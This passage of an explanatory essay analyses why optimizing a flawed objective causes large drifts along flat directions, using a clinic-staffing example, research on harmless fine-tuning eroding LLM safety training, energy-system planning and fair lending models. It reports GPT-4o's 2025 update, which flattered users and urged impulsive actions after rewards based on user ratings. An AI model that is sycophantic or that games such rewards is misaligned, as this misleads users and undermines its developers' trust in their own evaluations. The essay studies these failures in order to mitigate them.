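By the second condition, the first term hardly touches the sensitive directions. The second term can, because K turns q into a different vector. Let γ be the length of the part of Kq that lies in the sensitive directions, with each component multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue in F. The move in those directions, weighted in the same way, has length ½γt². The alignment loss is half the square of this:

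alignment loss ≈ γ²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time t multiplies the loss by 16. If the gradient pointed partly into the sensitive directions at the start, movement along them would be proportional to t and the loss to t², so doubling the time would only quadruple the loss.

A model with two weights, x and y, shows the effect. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is −x + 0.02xy and the alignment loss is 50y². Both weights start at zero, where the fine-tuning loss has no slope in y, so training at first changes only x. But as x grows, the term 0.02xy gives the loss a slope in y, and training starts to lower y too.

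| Training time | x | y | Alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.01 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.16 | 1.28 |

By time 4, the fine-tuning loss has fallen by about 4 points, and the term with y contributes only 0.013 of that. A developer who watches the fine-tuning loss would have no reason to look at y, although y affects safety a hundred times as much as it affects the loss.

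This mechanism differs from the clinic planner's case, where the choice moved far because the objective had little curvature to stop it. Here the curvature of the fine-tuning loss causes the drift, through the entry of K that links x and y. Without curvature, training would follow a straight line along x and never change y. The harmful part of the move is also short, at 0.16 compared with 4. In both cases, the harmful move barely changes the optimizer's objective but steeply changes a value the objective omits. This is the same comparison of curvatures that mattered for patients' journeys.

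The three conditions aren't enough to guarantee a loss, because the sensitive directions can turn as the weights change. Suppose the alignment loss in the example is 50(y + 0.01x²)². At the start, this function has the same Fisher matrix as 50y², and all three conditions hold with the same γ. But training now follows the curve y = −0.01x² almost exactly, and the alignment loss is zero along that curve. At time 4 the alignment loss is about 0.000003 instead of 1.28. An appendix to the theory excludes this example by also requiring the drift to outpace the turning of the sensitive directions. So the claim that fine-tuning must degrade safety depends on how a model's sensitive directions move during training, as well as on the geometry at the start.

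### What the experiments tested

The paper that introduced the theory reports fine-tuning two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, in two ways. One adjusted all the weights. The other was LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Each model was then given 520 harmful requests, and another AI model rated the harmfulness of the responses from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings after fine-tuning on three harmless tasks.

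| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, all weights | LLaMA, LoRA | LLaMA, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 ordinary instructions | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |

Fine-tuning on harmless data clearly weakened Qwen's safety training, and mathematics problems weakened it most. LLaMA hardly changed when fine-tuned with LoRA, and on two tasks its harmfulness rating fell slightly, which conflicts with the paper's statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. Qwen's learning rate was twice LLaMA's, which may explain part of the difference between the models.

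The researchers found some support for the theory's first condition. Their estimate of F, made from 100 safe responses, had a few large eigenvalues followed by a rapid decline. Part of this pattern is automatic, since an average built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 eigenvalues above zero. They also had to compress the gradients of each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers because the full F is far too large to compute.

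They next calculated an "overlap score" for each fine-tuned model, ΔᵀFΔ, using the compressed F and the actual change in weights, Δ. A higher score should mean more damage to safety. They compared the harmless tasks with datasets that contained bad advice or openly harmful answers. When they trained all the weights, the harmless tasks had substantially lower scores than most of the other datasets. One exception was a dataset of ordinary instructions that other researchers had selected because they weaken safety training. It made both models less safe, but its overlap scores did not clearly stand out from those of the harmless tasks.

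The mathematics problems also raise doubt about how well the overlap score predicts damage. Training all of Qwen's weights on them led to a harmfulness of 3.42, not far below the 3.78 to 3.98 that followed training on bad advice or harmful answers. The researchers' description of the harmless tasks implies that these problems had a low overlap score. If they did, the score sorted datasets by their content better than it predicted the damage from training on them.

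Under LoRA, the overlap score did not clearly track harmfulness. The researchers suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, so an F computed before fine-tuning no longer describes the model. In Shenfeld and his coauthors' experiment with digits, nearly the same quadratic form (the weight change scaled by the Fisher matrix of the old task) explained only 58 percent of the variation in forgetting. The formula is a local approximation, and fine-tuning may move the weights outside the region where it holds.

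None of these experiments tested the fourth-power law, which would have required measuring safety repeatedly during training and checking whether the loss grew 16-fold each time the training time doubled. The researchers instead compared finished models. They also did not estimate γ, because doing so takes too much computation for models of this size. They cite reports of refusals that collapse within a few steps as consistent with the law, but quadratic growth, or a basin with a steep edge of the kind Chen and his coauthors found, could also look like a sudden collapse. The derivation also supports the law only over a limited range of t, large enough for the bending to outweigh any initial overlap and small enough for the approximations to hold.

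### Does safety have directions of its own?

Whether ordinary tests would detect a drift in the sensitive directions depends on what else those directions affect. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that matter only for safety. For five open models from the Llama and Qwen families, they computed how alignment training had changed the weights and extracted the main directions of this change. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics or harmful material and kept only the part of each resulting weight change that lay in those directions.

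The directions were powerful but not specific. When both kept the same share of the change, these directions improved performance in mathematics more than random directions did, and they also raised harmfulness more when the change came from harmful material. When Ponkshe and his coauthors removed the directions instead, usefulness and harmfulness fell together. Changes from safety training resembled changes from harmful training no more than they resembled changes from mathematics training.

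This is only indirect evidence about the 2026 theory. Ponkshe and his coauthors derived their directions from changes in weights, while the theory uses the eigenvectors of F. The theory also doesn't require the sensitive directions to be exclusive to safety. But if the same directions are steep for many skills, a drift along them should often show up in tests of those skills too. It won't always, since the Mistral model's safety failed before its general knowledge did.

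### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

A change in behavior can also escape notice even when a company tests a model in several ways before releasing it. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

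OpenAI trains such models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the models' behavior. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favor more agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of each change.

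The tests before release mostly looked good. Offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, among other things. In an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured it. The company relied on the positive results, a decision it later called wrong.

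The A/B test was a weak check on this update because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also the basis of the new reward. If users rate flattery too highly, the error affects both the training and the test, and a more flattering model does better on each. The clinic planner had the same problem when a check against the specified objective showed an improvement equal to the actual loss. Ratings given right after a reply also can't reflect what happens when the user acts on it. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop.

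OpenAI reported no measurement of curvature, so we can't tell whether sycophancy lay along a flat direction of GPT-4o's training objective. The combined change in the reward may not have been small, and users' approval suggests that the measured objective rose as the model became more agreeable. But if candid and flattering replies had earned nearly equal rewards before the update, even a weak new signal could have shifted the model toward flattery. Checking this would require the rewards and their weights, which OpenAI's account does not include.

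## How can a designer limit the harm without losing much performance?

The planner's error moved the plan a long way because changing the split barely changes the objective's value. A designer can make the objective less flat by penalizing departures from a default plan. The designer can also choose among the near-optimal plans by another criterion, or find out what the objective omits and add it.

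### Staying close to a default

Let x be the plan's position along the split and b the default's position, both measured in steps from the best plan by the intended objective. The planner subtracts a penalty of ½a(x − b)² from the specified objective, where a is the penalty's weight. With a gradient error of g and a curvature of k, the penalized objective is level where

g − kx − a(x − b) = 0, which gives x = (g + ab)/(k + a).

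This is a weighted average of the default, b, and the choice without a penalty, g/k. The default's share is a/(k + a). Along the split, where g is 0.1 and k is 0.01, a penalty weight of 0.1 gives the default a share of 10/11. The last column of the table assumes, as before, that the intended optimum is also best for patients' journeys, which have a curvature of 1.

| Default's position | Plan's position | Own loss | Loss through longer journeys |
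|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.004 | 0.41 |
| −10 | −8.2 | 0.33 | 33 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 20 | 19.1 | 1.8 | 182 |

A perfect default cuts the move from 10 steps to 0.91. A default that is 10 steps off in the same direction as the error gives no improvement, and one farther off in that direction leaves patients worse off than no penalty would. With these numbers, the penalty helps if the default lies between −12 and 10.

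A good default can stand in for a value the planner has never thought of. If patients have arranged their lives around the default, a penalty weight of 0.1 on departures from it has exactly the same effect on the choice as counting journeys at a tenth of their true curvature.

The penalty has little effect along the total, where the default's share is 1 percent. If the default has about seven too few staff at each clinic, the planner still corrects 99 percent of the shortfall. When the specified objective is accurate, a default that is off by b causes an own loss of at most ab²/8, regardless of the curvature. For b = 10 and a = 0.1, this limit is 1.25 points, and the actual losses are 0.05 along the total and 0.41 along the split.

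The best weight depends on how far the planner trusts the default. If the gradient error and the default's position have independent errors with mean zero and standard deviations σ and β, the weight that minimizes the average loss is

a = σ²/(kβ²).

With σ = 0.1 and β = 10, the best weight is 0.01, and the plan typically misses by 7.1 steps instead of 10. If the default is typically off by only 1 step, the best weight rises to 1 and the plan misses by about 1 step.

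A KL penalty applies the same idea to language models, with the reference model as the default. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that when the reference model is poor, a strong penalty limits how good the trained model can become, while a weak one lets it exploit errors in the reward.

The penalty also contains no information about which answers are correct. As *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out, it limits how much a policy changes but not in which direction. It limits change only on the prompts where training measures it, so the policy can still drift on other prompts during fine-tuning.

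Some training methods move the default by periodically replacing the reference model with the current one. In theory, doing this n times has the same effect as dividing the penalty's weight by n, because each round multiplies the odds of high-reward answers again. The planner would lose protection in a similar way. If it started with a perfect default and reset that default after each round, its plan would be 6.1 steps off after ten rounds.

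But in the experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026), resetting the reference model led to a significantly higher true reward than training in a single stage, even though the measured reward was roughly in the range the theory predicts. The paper attributes the difference to the path training takes, which a formula for the final optimum can't describe.

A designer can also make the penalty stronger in some directions than in others. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes responses whose representations in the reward model lie far from the average for the reference data. The penalty grows faster with distance in directions where those data vary little, since the reward model has less evidence there. For the planner, this would mean a heavier penalty on staffing patterns that the clinics have rarely tried.

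The most serious objection to defaults is that they may be unjust. Suppose clinic A has too many staff because earlier planners neglected the neighborhood around B, and the best plan under the present planner's objective correctly moves 10 steps back toward B. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the plan moves less than 1 step, because the full correction improves the objective by only half a point and the penalty easily outweighs that gain. Anchoring to a default therefore preserves past injustice most strongly in flat directions, where it also gives the most protection against error.

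### Choosing within the near-optimal set

Instead of setting a penalty, the planner can decide how much performance to give up, and then choose by a further criterion among all the plans within that tolerance. Along a direction with curvature k, a tolerance of L allows a move of

√(2L/k)

either way. A tolerance of 0.5 points allows 10 steps along the split but only 0.3 along the total. Doubling these distances requires four times the tolerance.

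The planner can calculate this set only from the specified objective, so the gradient error shifts the set's center. With an error of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.5, the set runs from 0 to 20 along the split. If the planner then picks the plan with the shortest journeys, it chooses 0, and neither care nor journey length gets worse. With a tolerance of 0.1, the lowest value in the set is 5.5, but choosing it still reduces the loss due to longer journeys from 50 points to 15.

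A further criterion that keeps improving in one direction pushes the choice to the edge of the set. If the criterion's slope is the vector v, the choice moves from the center in the direction H⁻¹v. This is the displacement formula again, so flat directions amplify the effect of the further criterion just as they amplify the effect of the original error. If the planner picks the plan with the lowest heating bill, and the bill falls with each step toward A, the plan ends up at 20. The specified objective then falls by 0.5 points, but the intended objective falls by 2 points and patients lose 200 through longer journeys.

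The criterion can instead be closeness to a default, which leads to the same plans as the penalty. With a perfect default, a penalty weight of 0.1 loses 0.41 points on the specified objective, and setting the tolerance to 0.41 points gives the same plan. The planner may find it easier to state a tolerance in points of patient benefit than to choose a penalty weight.

### Energy plans with nearly the same cost

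Energy modelers explore near-optimal sets with a family of methods called modeling to generate alternatives. A typical model finds the cheapest power system that meets demand, but leaves out considerations such as public opposition to wind turbines and transmission lines. The modelers then limit the extra cost to a few percent and search for plans that differ as much as possible.

*The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model* (Neumann and Brown, 2019) applies this approach to a fully renewable European electricity system. The cheapest version of that system costs 246 billion euros a year, and the table shows how far plans can differ from it. A gigawatt (GW) is roughly the capacity of a large nuclear reactor.

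| Extra cost | Possible change |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | About 200 GW more or less onshore wind, or 150 GW more or less offshore wind |
| 1% | A third less solar |
| 4% | No onshore wind |
| 7.5% | No offshore wind |
| 10% | No solar |

As with the two clinics, the objective is flat in the split between onshore and offshore wind and steeper in their total. At an extra cost of 0.5 percent, the combined capacity can vary by only about 100 GW, less than either kind can vary separately. Even at 10 percent, the system needs more than 500 GW of wind, about two thirds of the capacity in the cheapest plan.

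The solar figures also fit the square-root rule. If removing a third of the solar capacity adds 1 percent to the cost, the rule implies that removing all of it adds 9 percent, close to the actual 10. Simple proportion would give 3 percent. The fit is a little surprising because the model is linear and its near-optimal set has straight edges. With so many constraints, the edges may be short enough for the set to look nearly smooth.

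These results assume one set of technology costs, which could be wrong. *Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations for Renewable Power Systems* (Neumann and Brown, 2021) therefore repeated the search under many possible costs for wind, solar, batteries and hydrogen storage, solving more than 50,000 optimization problems. At an extra cost of up to 8 percent, any solar capacity from 100 to 1,000 GW appeared feasible under 90 percent of the cost assumptions. Planners could probably also either expand the transmission grid by 30 percent or triple it.

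Such ranges describe one technology at a time, and a near-optimal system can't reach all their extremes at once. Neumann and Brown found that a system with less than 200 GW of solar and less than 600 GW of wind was unlikely to be near-optimal, because it would generate too little electricity. A government that promises voters the minimum of both will therefore exceed its cost limit.

In *G-ORACLE*, Hajikazemi and Steinke (2026) report similarly wide ranges for a European model that also allows gas plants. With up to 5 percent extra cost, onshore wind varied from 236 to 535 GW, fixed solar panels from 184 to 1,290 GW, and battery storage from 0 to 2,336 GWh. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025), which studies imports of fuels made with electricity, allows up to 10 percent extra cost.

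Varying the assumed costs differs from exploring the near-optimal set, as *Trading off regional and overall energy system design flexibility* (2023) explains. A plan that is optimal under different costs need not be near-optimal under the original ones. For the clinics, gradient errors of up to 0.1 in each direction move the plan by up to 10 steps along the split and 0.01 steps along the total. A tolerance of 0.5 also allows up to 10 steps along the split, but 32 times as much movement along the total.

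The search method affects which plans people see. Most methods pick a direction and return the furthest near-optimal plan in it, so they find plans at the edge of the near-optimal set. *ORACLE* (Turan, Moret and Bardow, 2025) presents a method that maps the whole set to within a chosen accuracy. It compares this method with five common ones on a model of Switzerland's energy system, exploring how much capacity near-optimal plans could have in six technologies. The new method reached an accuracy of 0.1 GW after 144 runs, while none of the others could guarantee even 1 GW after 200.

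One common method missed a near-optimal plan with moderate amounts of solar, wind and gas. The closest plan it found had a lot of wind and no solar, so a policymaker relying on it might conclude that the moderate mix was too expensive. In linear models like these, any mixture of near-optimal plans is also near-optimal, so a planner who has only extreme plans can average them. Averaging also reduces the risk that a mistaken criterion pushes the choice to the edge of the near-optimal range.

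Near-optimal plans can differ greatly in how they affect particular regions. In the 2019 study, if the system had to cut emissions by 95 percent instead of eliminating them, any single European country could do without any one generation or storage technology at an extra cost of no more than 5 percent. Its neighbors would have to make up the difference. Neumann and Brown also found that plans with less transmission had much more even power generation across regions, for a limited extra cost. They measured evenness only in plans they had found for other reasons, so fairer plans may exist within the same cost limit.

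### Equally accurate models with different effects

A firm has the same freedom when it trains a model to decide who gets a loan, because for a given number of mistakes, accuracy doesn't depend on how they are divided between groups of applicants. Suppose there are 100 applicants in each of two groups, X and Y, and 60 in each group would repay. One model wrongly rejects 20 good applicants from Y, and another wrongly rejects 10 from each group. Both are right about 180 of the 200 applicants, but the first approves 60 people from X and 40 from Y, while the second approves 50 from each.

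*Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) argues that being able to choose among equally accurate models lets developers pursue other values without giving up accuracy. It also makes decisions harder to justify, because a rejected applicant may learn that an equally accurate model would have treated them better. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) distinguishes models that make different predictions about the same person, which changes who gets a loan, from models that work differently but make the same predictions.

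US discrimination law can make a firm liable for failing to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would serve its business goals equally well. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue that firms should have to show that they searched reasonably for such an alternative before using a model with discriminatory effects. According to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), various federal and state regulators have told firms to search for these alternatives.

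However, the law doesn't clearly state how much added cost a firm must accept for a less discriminatory alternative. According to *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the US housing department said in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs". In 2023 it said that some added cost doesn't rule an alternative out.

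Hays and his coauthors address the related question of when a firm can stop searching. In their approach, a firm repeats the same training procedure with different random choices, keeps the models that are accurate enough, and selects the one with the smallest measured gap between the groups' approval rates. It can stop when the expected benefit of training one more model is less than the cost. The firm can't know this benefit exactly, so they derive an upper limit on it that holds with high probability. The firm could show this limit to a court.

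On public credit and housing data, about 60 models were enough to bring the gain from each additional model down to hundredths of a percent, and in several cases fewer than ten were enough. Searching more models has diminishing returns. For example, if the gap is normally distributed across models with a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 2, the smallest gap averages 6.9 points among 10 models, 5.4 among 60, and 3.5 among 1,000.

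Repeated training finds only the kinds of model that the chosen procedure tends to produce. A better alternative might use different data or variables, and Hays and his coauthors describe their method as one part of a larger search. The measured gap also comes from a limited sample, so the model that looks fairest may look that way partly by chance.

The criterion may also be incomplete. In the example with 200 applicants, switching to the second model closes the gap in approval rates but denies loans to 10 people from X who would have repaid. A firm that looks only at approval rates might not notice these people. It could audit who loses from the switch and check, for example, whether they all live in the same poor district.

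### Where to ask about missing values

The planner can't ask patients about everything, so it makes sense to start where the omitted value is likely to curve more than the objective and an error could move the plan far. If the omitted value has curvature c and no slope at the intended optimum, the omitted loss is cg²/(2k²). The planner can roughly estimate c for each possible change and rank the changes by this loss. The table ranks them for a gradient error of 0.1 in every direction.

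| Change | Curvature of objective | Guessed omitted curvature | Ratio | Move | Possible omitted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split between clinics | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Morning or evening hours | 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 1 | 5 |
| Which rooms staff use | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Total staff | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |

The curvature ratio is the same for the split and the opening hours, but the planner should ask about the split first because the same error moves it ten times as far. The objective is as flat along the choice of rooms as along the split, but the rooms matter much less because patients hardly care which one they use. The planner should also ask whether patients already want to move in a particular direction, because the omitted slope would then add to the possible loss.

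Even a rough estimate of patients' preferences removes most of the harm. Counting journeys in the objective has the same effect as the penalty for leaving a default, where the default is the split patients prefer and the weight is the estimated curvature, or how strongly they mind departures from that split. If the planner estimates this curvature at half its true value, an error of 0.1 moves the plan only 0.2 steps, and care and journeys together lose 0.02 points instead of 50.5. If the planner gets the curvature right but mistakes the preferred split by 2 steps, the loss is 2.2 points. Finding out which split patients prefer is therefore more useful than measuring the curvature exactly.

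People may find it easier to judge complete plans than abstract priorities. Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders*, tested this in Longyearbyen, an Arctic town moving away from coal. They calculated 56,050 workable energy systems costing up to 125 percent more than the cheapest. 126 residents then adjusted five kinds of investment with sliders that allowed only workable systems, and saw the effects on prices, emissions, land use and other measures.

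Most residents chose considerable investment in solar power and hydrogen storage, though the cheapest system had neither. For almost every measure, residents who said it was a priority chose systems that did better on it, on average, than the systems other residents chose. Emissions were the most common priority, at 69 percent.

But the residents chose systems that cost much more than they said they would accept. The median choice cost 91 percent more than the cheapest system, while the median acceptable increase was 15 percent. Vågerö and his coauthors suggest that the total cost may not have felt real, or that some residents expected the Norwegian government to pay, since it already subsidizes the town. All participants also started from the same arbitrary design, which may have influenced their answers. If the stated 15 percent was closer to what residents wanted, a planner who relied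 on the 91 percent would set far too large a tolerance.

Residents also asked for options missing from the sliders, including coal, nuclear power and lower consumption. Concrete plans can therefore reveal omissions the designer didn't anticipate. But this works only if someone in the room notices the omission, and a planner can't prioritize a value that nobody has thought of. A default that people have lived with for years offers some protection for such values, because people have had time to object to its worst effects. The protection is weakest for people whose objections earlier planners ignored.
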